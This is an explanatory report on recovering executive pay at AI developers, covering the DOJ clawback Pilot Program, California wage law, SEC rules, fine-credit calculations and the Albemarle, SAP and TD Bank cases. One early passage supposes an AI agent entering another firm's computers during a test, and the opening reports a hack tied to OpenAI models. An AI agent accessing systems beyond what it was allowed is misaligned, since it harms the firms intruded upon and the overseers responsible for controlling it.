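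No court has found that OpenAI or any of its employees committed a crime. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against the company in November. The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and is a public nuisance under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

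The incident still raises the question of whose pay a company could recover after something similar. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed and failed to act on several earlier warning signs. Willful blindness requires a person to suspect something and deliberately avoid confirming it, so missing a warning does not qualify. Failing to act on a warning is harder to classify without knowing who saw it and what they believed it meant.

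*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability would not be enough for the Pilot Program either. A manager who fails to foresee what a reasonable person would have expected is careless, so even if a court accepted that the attack was foreseeable, that would not show that any particular manager had been willfully blind.

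Suppose instead that an AI agent at the hypothetical Company A enters another firm's computers during a test. A manager who received no alerts, or who honestly took them for false alarms, would probably be outside the program. Suspecting a real intrusion and telling staff not to check the logs would look like willful blindness. A manager who confirmed the intrusion and let the agent continue would have known about it, and might also be one of the wrongdoers.

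The program's wording leaves it unclear whether such cases are covered. An AI agent is not an employee, but the supervisor rule also covers people in charge of a "business area engaged in the misconduct". A prosecutor could argue that a team running an agent is such an area even if nobody on the team gave the harmful instruction. That argument would matter only if there were a crime to settle, and unplanned behavior by an AI system is not in itself a crime.

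An AI developer can set a stricter standard in its own contracts. When the Department of Justice released the AI compliance memorandum, Stephen Weiss, co-chair of its Super Intelligence Task Force, urged companies to "scope agent authority" and "monitor impact in real time". A developer that does this could record who approved each agent's permissions and who had to watch its alerts, then reduce those employees' bonuses if they skipped the required checks.

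The reduction should depend on the skipped checks and not on the harm, so that employees have no reason to hide an incident.

### Finding a right to the money

Even with proof of misconduct, a company can usually recover an employee's pay only if a term in the bonus plan, the equity plan, the grant agreement or a recovery policy that the employee accepted allows it. These documents can conflict. For example, a company-wide policy might allow recovery for "any serious misconduct", while an earlier grant agreement allows it only after a criminal conviction.

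A company can add a recovery term to future pay more easily than to past pay. The Supreme Court of California has explained that an employer can generally change the terms of at-will employment, which either side can end at any time, and that an employee who keeps working after notice of the change has accepted it. But the change must not break a law or an existing contract. Company A could put a recovery term in next year's bonus plan, but it would probably need the head of product's agreement to add one to shares it has already granted.

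### Federal recovery rules

Two federal rules already provide for recovering pay from executives, but they mainly address inaccurate financial statements and would often not cover the conduct that matters at an AI developer.

Under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 10D-1, companies listed on a US stock exchange must have a written policy for recovering incentive pay after an accounting restatement, which is a correction of published accounts. If a current or former executive officer received too much incentive pay in the three fiscal years before the company needed the restatement, the company must recover the excess on a "no-fault" basis, meaning even if the executive did nothing wrong (Mayer Brown, 2022). For example, if an executive earned a $500,000 bonus on reported revenue but would have earned $400,000 on the corrected revenue, the company must recover $100,000.

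Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers only a company's chief executive and chief financial officer. If misconduct leads the company to restate its accounts, they must repay bonuses and equity pay received in the 12 months after the faulty accounts came out, along with any profit from selling company shares in that period. They can owe the money even if someone else committed the misconduct. Only the SEC can enforce the section, so the company cannot use it to sue its own executives.

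| | Rule 10D-1 | Section 304 | Pilot Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Restatement | Restatement caused by misconduct | Crime that the company settles with the Criminal Division |
| People covered | Current and former executive officers | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Wrongdoers of any rank, and supervisors who knew or were willfully blind |
| Personal fault | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
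| Pay covered | Excess incentive pay over three fiscal years | Bonuses, equity pay and share profits over 12 months | Any compensation |
| Who acts | The company must recover | The SEC can sue | The company chooses whether to try |

Hiding failed safety tests at the hypothetical Company A would not normally make its accounts wrong. They might need correcting if the company had recorded revenue it was not entitled to under the customer's contract. Even then, Rule 10D-1 would not cover most of the head of product's wealth, which is in shares that vest with time. The rule covers only pay that depends on financial results or the share price. Neither rule would apply if the company were private and had no securities registered with the SEC.

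A policy written only to satisfy Rule 10D-1 would therefore do little against this kind of misconduct. Listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta must have a policy that satisfies the rule. To recover pay over falsified safety results, a developer also needs a clause that covers misconduct.

### Withholding, forfeiture or clawback

The practical difference between the methods is mostly who has to sue. If a company withholds a bonus or cancels unvested shares, the employee must decide whether a lawsuit is worth the cost. In a clawback, the company must make that decision if the employee refuses to pay.

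Suppose Company A wants to recover a $500,000 bonus it paid an employee last year. A lawsuit would cost $300,000 and have a 50% chance of success, so the company would recover $250,000 on average, less than its legal fees. It could instead cancel the employee's unvested shares with a board decision and a letter.

A lawsuit that costs more than it recovers can still be worth bringing if other employees notice and behave more carefully. But the company would have to weigh that benefit against the risk of a public loss, which could make its recovery policy look hard to enforce.

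Withholding bonuses carries risk, and SAP had to defend doing so in court. A company that withholds a bonus an employee has already earned may still owe it, plus any penalties under local law.

### California law on pay the employee already has

Under section 221 of California's Labor Code, an employer may not collect or receive from an employee "any part of wages" that it has already paid. The Supreme Court of California has interpreted "wages" broadly to include bonuses, profit-sharing and restricted stock (shares that an employee cannot yet sell and may still lose).

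Clawing back last year's bonus is therefore difficult. If the bonus was an earned wage, section 221 appears to forbid the company from taking it back. A signed agreement may not help, because employers and employees cannot contract out of these wage rules.

The company's best reply is that the employee never earned the bonus. In *Schachter*, the court reasoned that an employee earns incentive pay only by meeting the plan's conditions. A plan could make honest reporting of test results one of those conditions and describe any payment made before they are met as an advance. The court did not decide whether section 221 would allow recovery under such a plan, so an AI developer could not be sure of getting the money back.

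A company might also sue over the losses that the employee's fraud caused. It would be claiming damages rather than the return of wages, but it would have to prove the fraud and the losses.

### California law on unvested stock

Unvested stock is much easier to cancel. David Schachter, a stockbroker at a firm that later became part of Citigroup, chose to take 5% of his 1995 pay in company stock at a 25% discount. The stock vested after two years, and employees who resigned or were fired for cause before then lost both the shares and the pay they had used to buy them.

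Schachter resigned in March 1996 and lost 82 shares. He accepted that he had no right to the shares but argued that the company owed him the pay he had exchanged for them. The Supreme Court of California ruled against him because he had agreed to earn that part of his compensation only by staying for two years, so the company owed him no earned wages when he left.

This is a strong precedent for AI developers. Schachter lost even though he had given up part of his salary for the shares, whereas most technology employees receive their grants without giving up salary they were already due. The decision also covers dismissal for cause, although Schachter had resigned.

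The Citigroup ruling does not let a company cancel shares whenever it likes. Citigroup's plan included a forfeiture term, and employees dismissed without cause got back the pay they had exchanged for shares. The court linked that arrangement to the principle that one party to a contract may not stop the other from completing it. An employee dismissed on weak evidence a week before $1 million of shares vested would have a reasonable argument that the company had stopped them from completing the contract.

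The same reasoning suggests that a company that might need to recover shares should delay vesting in new grants, so that it does not have to demand shares back later. If the shares at the hypothetical Company A had each vested a year later, only $4 million would have vested by now, and the company could cancel $12 million instead of $8 million. However, employees would value the shares less, and a developer competing for researchers might have to offer larger grants to compensate.

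### California's 2025 law on repayment contracts

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025), or AB 692, restricts contracts entered into on or after January 1, 2026 that make workers pay when they leave. It generally voids terms that, because a job ends, require the worker to pay the employer a debt, let the employer start collecting one, or impose a penalty, fee or cost. "Debt" includes money and personal property, so it could include shares.

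One exception covers payments at the start of a job that do not depend on specific performance, such as signing bonuses. The repayment terms must be in a separate agreement, and the employee must have at least five business days to consult a lawyer. The amount due must shrink evenly over a period of no more than two years, without interest, and the employee must have the option of taking the money at the end of that period instead. The employer can require repayment only if the employee chooses to leave or is dismissed for misconduct. Someone who received a $1 million signing bonus and resigned after six months of a two-year period would owe $750,000.

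AB 692 has no general exception for misconduct. A new contract that required an executive to return vested shares "on dismissal for fraud" could therefore be void, because the duty to return them would arise when the job ended. A term requiring their return "for fraud", whether or not the executive stayed, seems to fall outside the law's wording, but Section 221 could still block it.

Advisers differ in how broadly they describe the law. Bernstein (2026), in *New California Law Affects Payments to Executives That Are Subject to Repayment*, warns that it could invalidate any executive payment subject to repayment that does not fit an exception. This warning is sensible for a company drafting contracts, but the statute is narrower because it prohibits only terms that operate when the work relationship ends.

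Relying on *Schachter*, A&O Shearman's *AB 692* predicts that the law will be a limited concern for unvested incentive pay. The firm sees more legal risk when employees forfeit vested cash or equity on leaving. Proskauer's *New restrictions on California's stay or pay provisions* treats the law's effect on equity forfeiture and clawback terms as an open question.

A void term could be expensive if a company put it in every employee's contract. Workers can sue for their actual losses or $5,000 each, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If all 600 employees of the hypothetical Company A worked in California and signed it, the minimum would be $3 million before legal fees.

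### Applying the law to Company A

Suppose the head of product at the hypothetical Company A lives and works in California and received the shares in late 2024. AB 692 would not apply to a grant made then. But A&O Shearman notes that courts may treat a later amendment as a new agreement, so adding a recovery term now could bring the grant under the law.

| Pay at the invented Company A | Method | Likely result in California |
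|---|---|---|
| $500,000 bonus for this year, unpaid | Withholding | Strong if the plan makes compliance a condition of earning the bonus, weak if launch results alone earn it |
| $8 million of unvested shares | Forfeiture | Strong if the grant allows cancellation for misconduct or ends vesting on dismissal for cause |
| $8 million of vested shares | Clawback | Weak, because the shares are probably wages already paid |

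The company should first withhold the bonus and cancel the unvested shares. It could then ask the head of product to return some vested shares as part of settling its other claims. They might agree rather than face a fraud lawsuit, though lawyers would have to check that the agreement did not break the wage rules.

Choosing another state's law in the contract would probably not help, because employers generally cannot use such clauses to deprive people who mainly live and work in California of AB 692's protections, according to A&O Shearman. New York has had a similar law on repayment contracts in force since December 2025. Recovery may be even harder in some other countries.

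### Shares in a private company

A private company has no daily market price for its shares, so the company and the employee can disagree about what they are worth. Investors often buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights, while employees usually hold common shares. Suppose investors in Company A recently paid $40 per preferred share, but an independent valuer puts the common shares at $24. The head of product's 200,000 vested shares are worth $8 million at the investors' price and $4.8 million at the valuer's.

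The misconduct may also have raised the share price. If the failed tests became public and the price investors would pay fell to $30 a share, the same holding would be worth $6 million. A company that demands repayment in dollars has to justify both the price and the date it uses to value the shares. It can avoid much of this dispute by asking for the shares themselves, though it would still need a dollar figure to claim a credit against its fine.

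An executive whose wealth is mostly in shares that cannot be sold may have little cash, so a court judgment for $8 million could be impossible to collect. Letting the executive return shares instead of cash would solve this problem too, but the executive may already have paid tax on the shares and would then have a reason to resist giving up the full amount.

Restrictions on share sales can also help the company recover pay. Private companies often control when employees can sell their shares and who can take part in a sale. The hypothetical Company A could exclude the head of product from a share sale during the investigation, if its documents allowed that. It would have much less control over employees' sales after listing on a stock market.

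Some private companies have a right to buy back an employee's shares when the employee leaves. Buying the shares at full value recovers nothing, because the employee receives their worth in cash. Buying them for a token price would recover almost all of their value, but A&O Shearman says repurchase rights triggered by termination might violate AB 692.

Once an employee has sold their shares, the company has to pursue the proceeds. Suppose the head of product had sold 50,000 shares for $2 million, paid 40% in tax and spent the rest on a house. The company could demand $2 million from someone who kept only $1.2 million and no longer has it in cash. Some employees sold far more in OpenAI's October 2025 share sale, at $30 million each.

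A company could prepare for this by holding part of each seller's proceeds in escrow for a year. With 20% in escrow, the hypothetical company would still control $400,000 of the $2 million. The sale documents would have to include the condition from the start, and a California court might still treat the money as wages.

### OpenAI's exit terms

A company can also use its power over equity to silence people. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company for life. Employees who refused risked losing their vested equity. OpenAI could also exclude them from its share sales, which were the main way to turn equity into cash because the company was private.

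Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for the terms and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement promise from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

The threat could have kept former employees quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. A former employee with millions of dollars of equity had a strong reason not to risk losing it. Some of the people covered had worked on safety and may have known about problems that the public or the government needed to hear about.

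The terms were not a recovery policy for misconduct, but a badly written recovery policy could have the same effect. Suppose the invented Company A allowed itself to cancel shares for "conduct harmful to the company's reputation". The clause would cover an engineer who told a regulator about the hidden test results and a safety researcher who publicly criticized a launch.

The U.S. Department of Justice anticipated part of this problem in the Pilot Program. A company that tried to recover pay only from whistleblowers, or from people it suspected of cooperating with the government, might be showing bad faith. Prosecutors had sole discretion to judge a company's good faith, so one that did this could have lost the credit.

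That protection mattered only to a company seeking the credit, and employees could not enforce it. AB 692 may give California employees more protection, because terms in new contracts that take away vested equity when someone leaves are among the most likely to violate it.

A recovery clause should list specific misconduct, such as falsifying test results, deceiving a customer or destroying records. It should state that the company will never recover pay because an employee reported a suspected violation, whether internally or to the government. Someone outside the accused employee's reporting line should decide whether to recover pay, and should know whether the employee had raised concerns.

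Reporting should not give complete immunity, or an employee who falsified results could protect $8 million of shares by reporting the fraud the day before investigators found it. A company could reduce the penalty for people who came forward, with the largest reduction for those who did so before anyone else suspected a problem. It should take nothing from a person who discovered the fraud but took no part in it.

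### Keeping records of the attempt

Because prosecutors judge whether a company acted in good faith, the company needs to show why it pursued some people and not others. The most useful record is a list of everyone it considered, with the evidence against each person, the pay it could recover and the reason for its decision. If the hypothetical Company A took shares from two engineers and nothing from the chief executive, the list should include what the chief executive knew. It should also identify anyone who reported the problem, so that a reader can check whether the company treated those people worse.

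The company should keep the freeze notices, the contract terms it relied on, its demand letters and the employees' replies. The dates of these records matter because the company must start trying to recover the pay before the settlement. A demand letter sent a week before signing might meet that requirement, but it would look less sincere than one sent soon after the investigators identified the employee.

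If the company decides not to sue, it should record the estimated cost of suing, the chance of winning and the legal advice on section 221 or any foreign law that impeded recovery. It should make these estimates before it decides, because prosecutors could reasonably doubt a calculation that first appeared after they asked why an executive had kept $8 million.

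## Calculating the fine credit

Under the second part of the Pilot Program, a company could reduce its criminal fine by the amount of pay it had withheld or recovered. The program has probably expired, but its terms and the three cases decided under it are the best guide to how prosecutors would calculate a similar credit in the future.

### The procedure

To qualify, a company had to cooperate fully with prosecutors and carry out timely and appropriate remediation. It also needed a working program for recovering pay from the employees responsible, and it had to start recovering that pay in good faith before it settled. The calculation then had up to four steps:

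1. Prosecutors worked out the fine after every other reduction, including the percentage discount for cooperation and remediation.
2. They subtracted any pay the company had already withheld or recovered, dollar for dollar.
3. They also subtracted the pay the company was still seeking, but only provisionally. The company could put off paying that part of the fine while it pursued the money.
4. At the end of the agreement's term, the company paid the deferred sum minus whatever it had recovered. If it had tried in good faith and failed, prosecutors could let it keep up to 25% of the sum it had sought.

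The fourth step gave prosecutors the most freedom. The U.S. Department of Justice wrote that they "shall accord" the full reduction for recovered pay once a company qualified, but it let them decide whether to grant the good-faith credit. They might grant it, for example, if the company had spent heavily on litigation or was very likely to recover the money soon after the term ended.

On a strict reading, the memorandum promised full credit only for pay that companies recovered during the term of the agreement, but the Department of Justice also gave them immediate credit for pay they had withheld before settling.

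### A worked example

Suppose Company A owes a fine of $100 million after discounts. It has withheld $2 million in bonuses from the head of product and others who took part in the fraud, and it is trying to recover $8 million of vested shares from the head of product. It pays $90 million when it settles, because both the $2 million it withheld and the $8 million it is still seeking are subtracted from the fine.

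If the company recovers the full $8 million, it owes nothing more. If it recovers nothing, it owes another $8 million, or $6 million with the largest possible good-faith credit.

The credit is harder to calculate when the company recovers only part of the money. If it recovers $3 million, it owes $5 million before any good-faith credit. The memorandum sets that credit at up to 25% of the amount the company "attempted to clawback". Taken literally, that is 25% of $8 million, so the company could deduct another $2 million and owe $3 million.

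*Clawing Back the DOJ's Compensation Clawback Pilot Program* (Weinstein and Wells, 2024), by two lawyers at the firm Cadwalader, applies the 25% only to the amount the company failed to recover. In its example, a company seeks $100,000 and recovers $20,000. Its good-faith credit is 25% of the missing $80,000, so it still owes at least $60,000. By the same method, the hypothetical Company A could deduct 25% of $5 million, or $1.25 million, and would owe $3.75 million.

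The lawyers' reading is better. Under the literal reading, a company that recovered $7 million of the $8 million could claim $9 million in credit, more than it sought. The Department of Justice also described the credit in its midterm report as covering pay that a company "unsuccessfully attempts to recoup or withhold". The memorandum's drafters were probably thinking of a company that recovered nothing, for which both readings give the same credit. A company in this position should still ask prosecutors to put the formula in the agreement, since the two readings differ by $750,000 here.

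| Pay the invented Company A recovers | Further fine due at the end | Total fine |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $0 | $90 million |
| $3 million | $3.75 million to $5 million | $93.75 million to $95 million |
| Nothing | $6 million to $8 million | $96 million to $98 million |

The lower figure in each range assumes the full good-faith credit, and the higher figure assumes none.

The deferral also has some value in itself, because the program's terms did not include interest. If the hypothetical company earned 5% a year on the $8 million over a three-year term, it would make about $1.2 million even if it recovered no pay.

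### When pursuing the money pays off

Let R be the pay the company is seeking, L its legal costs and p its chance of success. If it wins, it gains R from the employee and another R from the smaller fine. If it loses after a good-faith attempt, it gains at most a quarter of R. Its average gain is therefore:

2Rp + 0.25R(1 − p) − L

Setting this to zero gives the chance of success at which the company breaks even:

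p = (L/R − 0.25) / 1.75

With R at $8 million and L at $3 million, p is about 7%. Without the program, the company would gain only R by winning and would need at least a 37.5% chance of success. The credit could therefore make pursuing vested shares worthwhile in California, where the company's legal claim to them is weak.

| Legal costs of recovering $8 million | Break-even chance without the program | With the program but no good-faith credit | With the full good-faith credit |
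|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 12.5% | 6% | Any chance |
| $3 million | 37.5% | 19% | 7% |
| $6 million | 75% | 37.5% | 29% |
| $12 million | Never worthwhile | 75% | 71% |

These figures assume that the company recovers everything or nothing, that it pays its own legal costs either way, and that the employee can afford to pay. They leave out taxes, interest, managers' time and the risk of a countersuit. The least certain assumption is that prosecutors grant the full 25% when the company recovers nothing, because they could grant no credit at all.

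The formula also holds only if the company recovers the money before the agreement ends. Three years may not be enough for a trial and an appeal. A company that won too late would keep the R it recovered but receive at most 25% of R in credit. If every win came late, the break-even chance in the $3 million case would rise from 7% to 12.5%.

The credit can encourage wasteful lawsuits, which Polite warned against when he announced the program. A company certain to win could spend almost $16 million on lawyers to recover $8 million and still come out ahead. The recovered pay and the reduced fine only transfer money, but the legal work uses up real resources. If legal costs were below $2 million, even a hopeless claim would be profitable with the full good-faith credit. Prosecutors would have to prevent this by refusing credit for claims with no serious prospect of success.

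The credit also raises the minimum a company should accept to settle with the employee. Suppose the hypothetical Company A has a 50% chance of winning the $8 million and would spend $3 million on the case. Without the program, suing is worth $1 million on average, so the company should accept any offer above that. With the program, suing is worth $6 million. Because a settlement would also earn credit, the company should accept about $2.3 million or more, assuming prosecutors give the full 25% credit on the amount it doesn't recover. The employee stands to lose $4 million on average at trial, plus legal fees, so both could still gain from settling.

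### Albemarle and SAP

Albemarle, the first company to receive the credit, had taken part in a bribery scheme to win business in Vietnam, Indonesia and India. According to its non-prosecution agreement (NPA), the Department of Justice's *Albemarle Corporation* (2023), the company dismissed eleven employees and withheld a total of $763,453 in bonuses from sixteen, an average of less than $48,000 each.

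Prosecutors first took 45% off the low end of the fine range, which left $99 million. They then subtracted the bonuses, which reduced the fine by another 0.77%, to $98,236,547. Albemarle might have saved far more by reporting sooner. It waited about 16 months after learning of possible misconduct in Vietnam and so missed its chance to avoid charges under the CEP.

SAP's credit was even smaller. The company withheld $109,141 in bonuses and defended the decision in what the U.S. Department of Justice called "substantial litigation". The credit came to about 0.09% of SAP's $118.8 million criminal penalty. Prosecutors agreed to count up to $55.1 million in payments to South African authorities toward the penalty, which left a U.S. share of $63.7 million. The bonus credit was 0.17% of that share.

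SAP gained $218,282 in total by keeping the bonuses and receiving the credit, and substantial litigation could easily cost more than that. But SAP may still have had good reasons to fight. Each percentage point of its 40% discount was worth $1.98 million, about 18 times the credit. If defending the decision persuaded prosecutors to add even one point, it was probably worth the legal fees. Paying the bonuses as soon as someone sued would also have given employees a reason to challenge future penalties.

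### TD Bank

TD Bank's case was much larger. In October 2024 its US holding company pleaded guilty to causing the bank to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering program and file inaccurate reports on cash transactions, and the bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Between 2019 and 2023, criminals laundered more than $671 million through the bank.

Part of the cause was the bank's "flat cost paradigm", a budget rule that spending was supposed to stay level from year to year. The bank applied the rule to its anti-money-laundering program even as its business and risks grew, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024). The board's audit committee repeatedly endorsed the rule. At the sentencing hearing in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, a prosecutor blamed it for staff shortages, backlogs of alerts about suspicious transactions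 and inadequate technology (transcript, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, 2024). Employees repeatedly proposed ways to monitor more transactions, but managers generally ignored or rejected the proposals.

An AI developer could create a similar problem by keeping its safety-testing budget flat while releasing more products. Taking bonuses from the executives responsible would punish them, but the company would still need to hire more testers.

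Prosecutors started with $500,000 a day for almost ten years, plus $723,098 in profit. They took off 20% for partial cooperation and remediation, which left about $1.437 billion, and then subtracted $2,065,000 for withheld pay, or 0.14% of the fine. Argentieri said in *Principal Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks* that the bank had cut bonuses for its chief executive and other executives. She called the cuts clawbacks, although the bank had only withheld future bonuses.

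TD Bank was also the first company to defer part of its fine under the program, holding back $5.5 million while it tried to withhold more pay. Under the program's usual terms, it would have settled that sum at the end of the agreement, about five years later, but the plea agreement set a deadline of January 31, 2025.

*TD Bank withheld $20 million from executives, employees* (Rubenfeld, 2025) reports that the bank withheld nearly $20 million more, far above the $5.5 million it had deferred, and so owed no further fine. Its total credit rose to $7,565,000, or 0.53% of the fine.

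| Company | Credit for withheld pay | Fine before the credit | Credit as a share of the fine | Value of one more percentage point of discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albemarle | $763,453 | $99 million | 0.77% | $1.8 million |
| SAP | $109,141 | $118.8 million | 0.09% | $1.98 million |
| TD Bank, at settlement | $2,065,000 | $1.437 billion | 0.14% | $18 million |
| TD Bank, including the deferred credit | $7,565,000 | $1.437 billion | 0.53% | $18 million |

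TD Bank received no credit for about $14.5 million of the pay it withheld after settling, because the agreement limited the extra credit to the deferred sum. A company in the same position should therefore estimate generously, since it pays the difference later if the estimate is too high but loses credit it could have earned if the estimate is too low. Prosecutors would need to check the estimate against a list of the employees and the pay involved.

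The bank's later pay decisions raise another problem, because a new award could offset an executive's pay cut. Leo Salom, its top US executive, received 35% less variable pay for 2024, and his total pay fell from $4.6 million to $3.5 million. But the bank also said it would grant him $2 million in share-based pay if the bank met certain targets in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *TD Cuts Top US Executive's Bonus in Wake of Laundering Scandal* (2025). The full award would more than replace the $1.1 million he lost.

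The bank considered Salom important to its recovery, and his lost pay may not have counted toward the credit. Still, the program's terms did not require companies to subtract replacement pay. Suppose a company withheld its head of product's $500,000 bonus, then gave the same employee a $1 million retention grant. The employee would be better off, yet the company could claim $500,000 in credit. Prosecutors might treat this as bad faith, but giving credit only for the employee's net loss would be simpler.

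### Criticism of the credit

Weinstein and Wells argued in February 2024 that the deferred reduction would neither reward companies enough nor shift much of the cost away from shareholders. They pointed out that Albemarle's credit was less than 0.5% of the roughly $218 million it paid to the Justice Department and the SEC. The share is 0.77% if the comparison excludes the surrendered profits, which the credit could not reduce. Either way, the credit alone seems unlikely to change a board's decision.

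Critics also objected that the program took little account of the burden on a company of recovering pay. It gave no separate credit for legal fees, reputational damage or the risk of a countersuit.

The Department of Justice took a more favorable view in its midterm report nine months later. It called the result a "double savings" because the company keeps the pay and also earns the credit, and it noted that the same step can increase the company's percentage discount.

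The department's argument works well for withheld bonuses. Albemarle saved about $1.5 million by keeping the money and receiving the credit, probably at little cost unless employees sued. But a company could have kept the bonuses without the program, so only half of that saving came from the credit. The lawyers' argument is stronger for small clawbacks. If a company spends $250,000 to recover $100,000, it loses money even if it wins and receives full credit.

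Another objection is that the program did not specify how certain a company had to be that an employee was guilty, who should decide, or whether wrongdoing had to be intentional. Weinstein and Wells warned that companies would reach inconsistent decisions.

The first agreements suggest that prosecutors did not demand much proof. The memorandum refers to employees who "engaged in wrongdoing", but Albemarle and SAP received credit for withholding pay from employees over "suspected wrongdoing". A lower standard of proof makes the credit easier to earn but increases the risk that a company will punish an innocent employee. An AI developer could reduce that risk by setting its own standard of proof and giving employees a chance to respond before it keeps their pay permanently.

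The lawyers also accused the department of leaving companies to punish individuals, which is its own job, when it can already seek fines from those individuals. The criticism has some merit, especially if a company punishes junior staff to protect its leaders. But a company can withhold a bonus on evidence too weak for a criminal conviction, and it can often act years before a trial. The credit also did not prevent prosecutors from charging the same people.

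Weinstein and Wells compared the program unfavorably with SEC Rule 10D-1, which excuses companies from recovering pay when doing so would cost more than it brings in. That comparison is less convincing, because the SEC requires companies to recover pay, while the fine credit was optional. A company that thought a lawsuit too expensive could choose not to sue and pay the full fine.

Their most practical objection is that trying to recover pay can delay removing a wrongdoer. Companies often offer departing employees severance in return for a promise not to sue. An employee who also faces a finding of fault and a demand to return past pay is less likely to agree to leave. In some countries a company may have only about 30 days to dismiss someone for cause, which is often too short to establish what they did.

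The hypothetical Company A should not keep its head of product in charge of the next release during a dispute over $8 million of shares. It could immediately end the executive's authority over releases and access to test records, then negotiate over pay. But it should be careful about giving up its claim to the shares in a severance agreement, since that would probably end any chance of credit for recovering them.

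### Valuing forfeited shares in a private company

The first three credits all involved bonuses, which are easy to count in dollars. AI developers pay mostly in equity, which the program had no rule for valuing. The $100 million example above therefore leaves out the head of product's 200,000 unvested shares.

Prosecutors would first have to decide whether cancelling those shares counts as withholding pay. The midterm report describes the credit as covering compensation "paid or otherwise due", and unvested shares are not yet due, since the employee might have resigned before they vested. Prosecutors could defer the credit and grant it on each date when shares would have vested. In the invented example, the remaining shares would all have vested within two years, before a three-year agreement ended.

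They would then need to choose a share price. The table shows how much the choice matters. It uses the same $40 and $24 prices as before and assumes the shares were worth $10 when the company granted them.

| Price used for 200,000 shares at the invented Company A | Credit | Share of the $100 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' price, $40 | $8 million | 8% |
| Independent valuation, $24 | $4.8 million | 4.8% |
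| Value at the time of the grant, $10 | $2 million | 2% |

Even at the lowest price, the credit for one employee's shares would be a larger percentage of the fine than the credit Albemarle, SAP or TD Bank received. Weinstein and Wells' objection that the credit is too small might therefore not apply to an AI developer. Prosecutors would instead worry that the company was overstating how much it had taken.

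The investors' price is probably too high, because investors paid it for preferred shares. It may also include value that the fraud created, in which case the government would be crediting the company for the results of its own crime. The value at the time of the grant avoids that problem but understates the employee's loss if the company has grown honestly since then.

An independent valuation of the common shares would be the best starting point, if the valuer knew about the misconduct. Private companies often want this valuation to be low because it affects the price employees pay for shares under their options. A company that had valued its shares at $24 for that purpose would struggle to justify $40 to prosecutors a month later.

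Cancelling shares also differs from withholding a bonus because it saves the company no cash. Other shareholders own slightly more of the company, while the government receives less money because of the fine credit. A developer short of cash would find it attractive to reduce its fine this way, and it could grant the same number of shares to a new employee the next day. Prosecutors might reasonably give less than a dollar of credit for each dollar of cancelled equity, although the program's formula gave credit dollar for dollar.

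Changing share prices make a deferral harder to settle. Suppose the hypothetical Company A defers $8 million of its fine while it tries to recover the head of product's 200,000 vested shares, which it values at $40 each. It recovers every share, but by then they are worth $25 each, or $5 million in total. If prosecutors use the later price, the company must pay the remaining $3 million of the deferred amount. If the price instead rises to $60, the shares are worth $12 million, but terms like TD Bank's would cap the credit at $8 million.

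The company and prosecutors could avoid this by agreeing on a share price when they settle and then basing the credit on the number of shares recovered. Recovering three-quarters of the shares would earn the company three-quarters of the $8 million, regardless of the later share price. The government would then bear the risk that the shares lose value, so prosecutors would have reason to insist on a cautious price.

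## Whether pay measures change conduct

No public study appears to have tested whether the Pilot Program reduced corporate crime. The closest evidence comes from studies of clawbacks for accounting errors and limits on bankers' bonuses, and from experiments in which people made decisions for small payments. This evidence suggests that people respond when they could lose pay, but often by finding another way to reach the same target.

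### Companies that chose to adopt clawbacks

Many US companies adopted clawback policies before Rule 10D-1 required them. These policies let boards recover pay that executives had earned on misstated accounts. Among industrial companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, the number with such policies rose from 19 in 2005 to 444 in 2009.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, compared 236 of these companies with 236 similar ones that had no clawback policy, using data from 2000 to 2009. They looked at two ways managers can inflate profits. One is to make optimistic accounting estimates, for example of how many customers will fail to pay. The other is to change the business itself, for example by cutting research or advertising to save money this year. Auditors and regulators rarely object to spending cuts, so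 they are unlikely to trigger a clawback.

Companies that adopted clawbacks reduced their use of profit-raising accounting estimates by about 2% of assets relative to similar companies. But they also cut spending on things like research and advertising by about 2.4% of assets. Total manipulation of profits rose slightly, though the increase fell just short of conventional statistical significance. About 58% of adopters shifted from accounting estimates to changes in business operations, compared with 30% of the other companies.

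The adopters that relied more on such changes did better at first. Their return on assets rose by about 1.9 percentage points in the year of adoption, but they lost nearly all of that gain within three years.

This finding could well apply to AI developers, because the shift was concentrated in companies with strong growth prospects, where missing a target can hurt the share price most. If the invented Company A clawed back pay over falsified test results, its head of product might stop falsifying them and plan fewer tests instead. Managers can also cut spending on safety research now without obvious harm until later.

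*Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk* (Babenko, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) found that share prices became less volatile at companies with clawbacks, partly because those companies invested more conservatively. But a steadier share price does not necessarily mean less danger to the public. For example, an AI developer could reduce its financial risk by releasing a popular product early.

Few researchers have looked at conduct outside finance. *Executive compensation clawbacks and corporate climate engagement* found that companies with clawbacks scored slightly higher, by about 0.12 standard deviations, on an index of climate engagement. The index counted steps such as appointing sustainability executives and joining climate coalitions, which a company can take without cutting its emissions. An AI developer could likewise appoint a safety executive without changing how it releases products.

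### Why adopters are hard to compare with other companies

The main weakness of these studies is that companies chose whether to adopt clawbacks. Suppose 2% of careful companies and 6% of careless ones publish wrong accounts each year, and only the careful ones adopt clawbacks. Adopters would then have a third of the error rate of other companies even if clawbacks had no effect.

On average, companies that adopted clawbacks were larger and more profitable than other companies, grew more slowly and had more independent boards. *Clawback provision adoption, corporate governance, and investment decisions* also found that well-governed companies were more likely to adopt clawbacks, while companies with entrenched chief executives were less likely.

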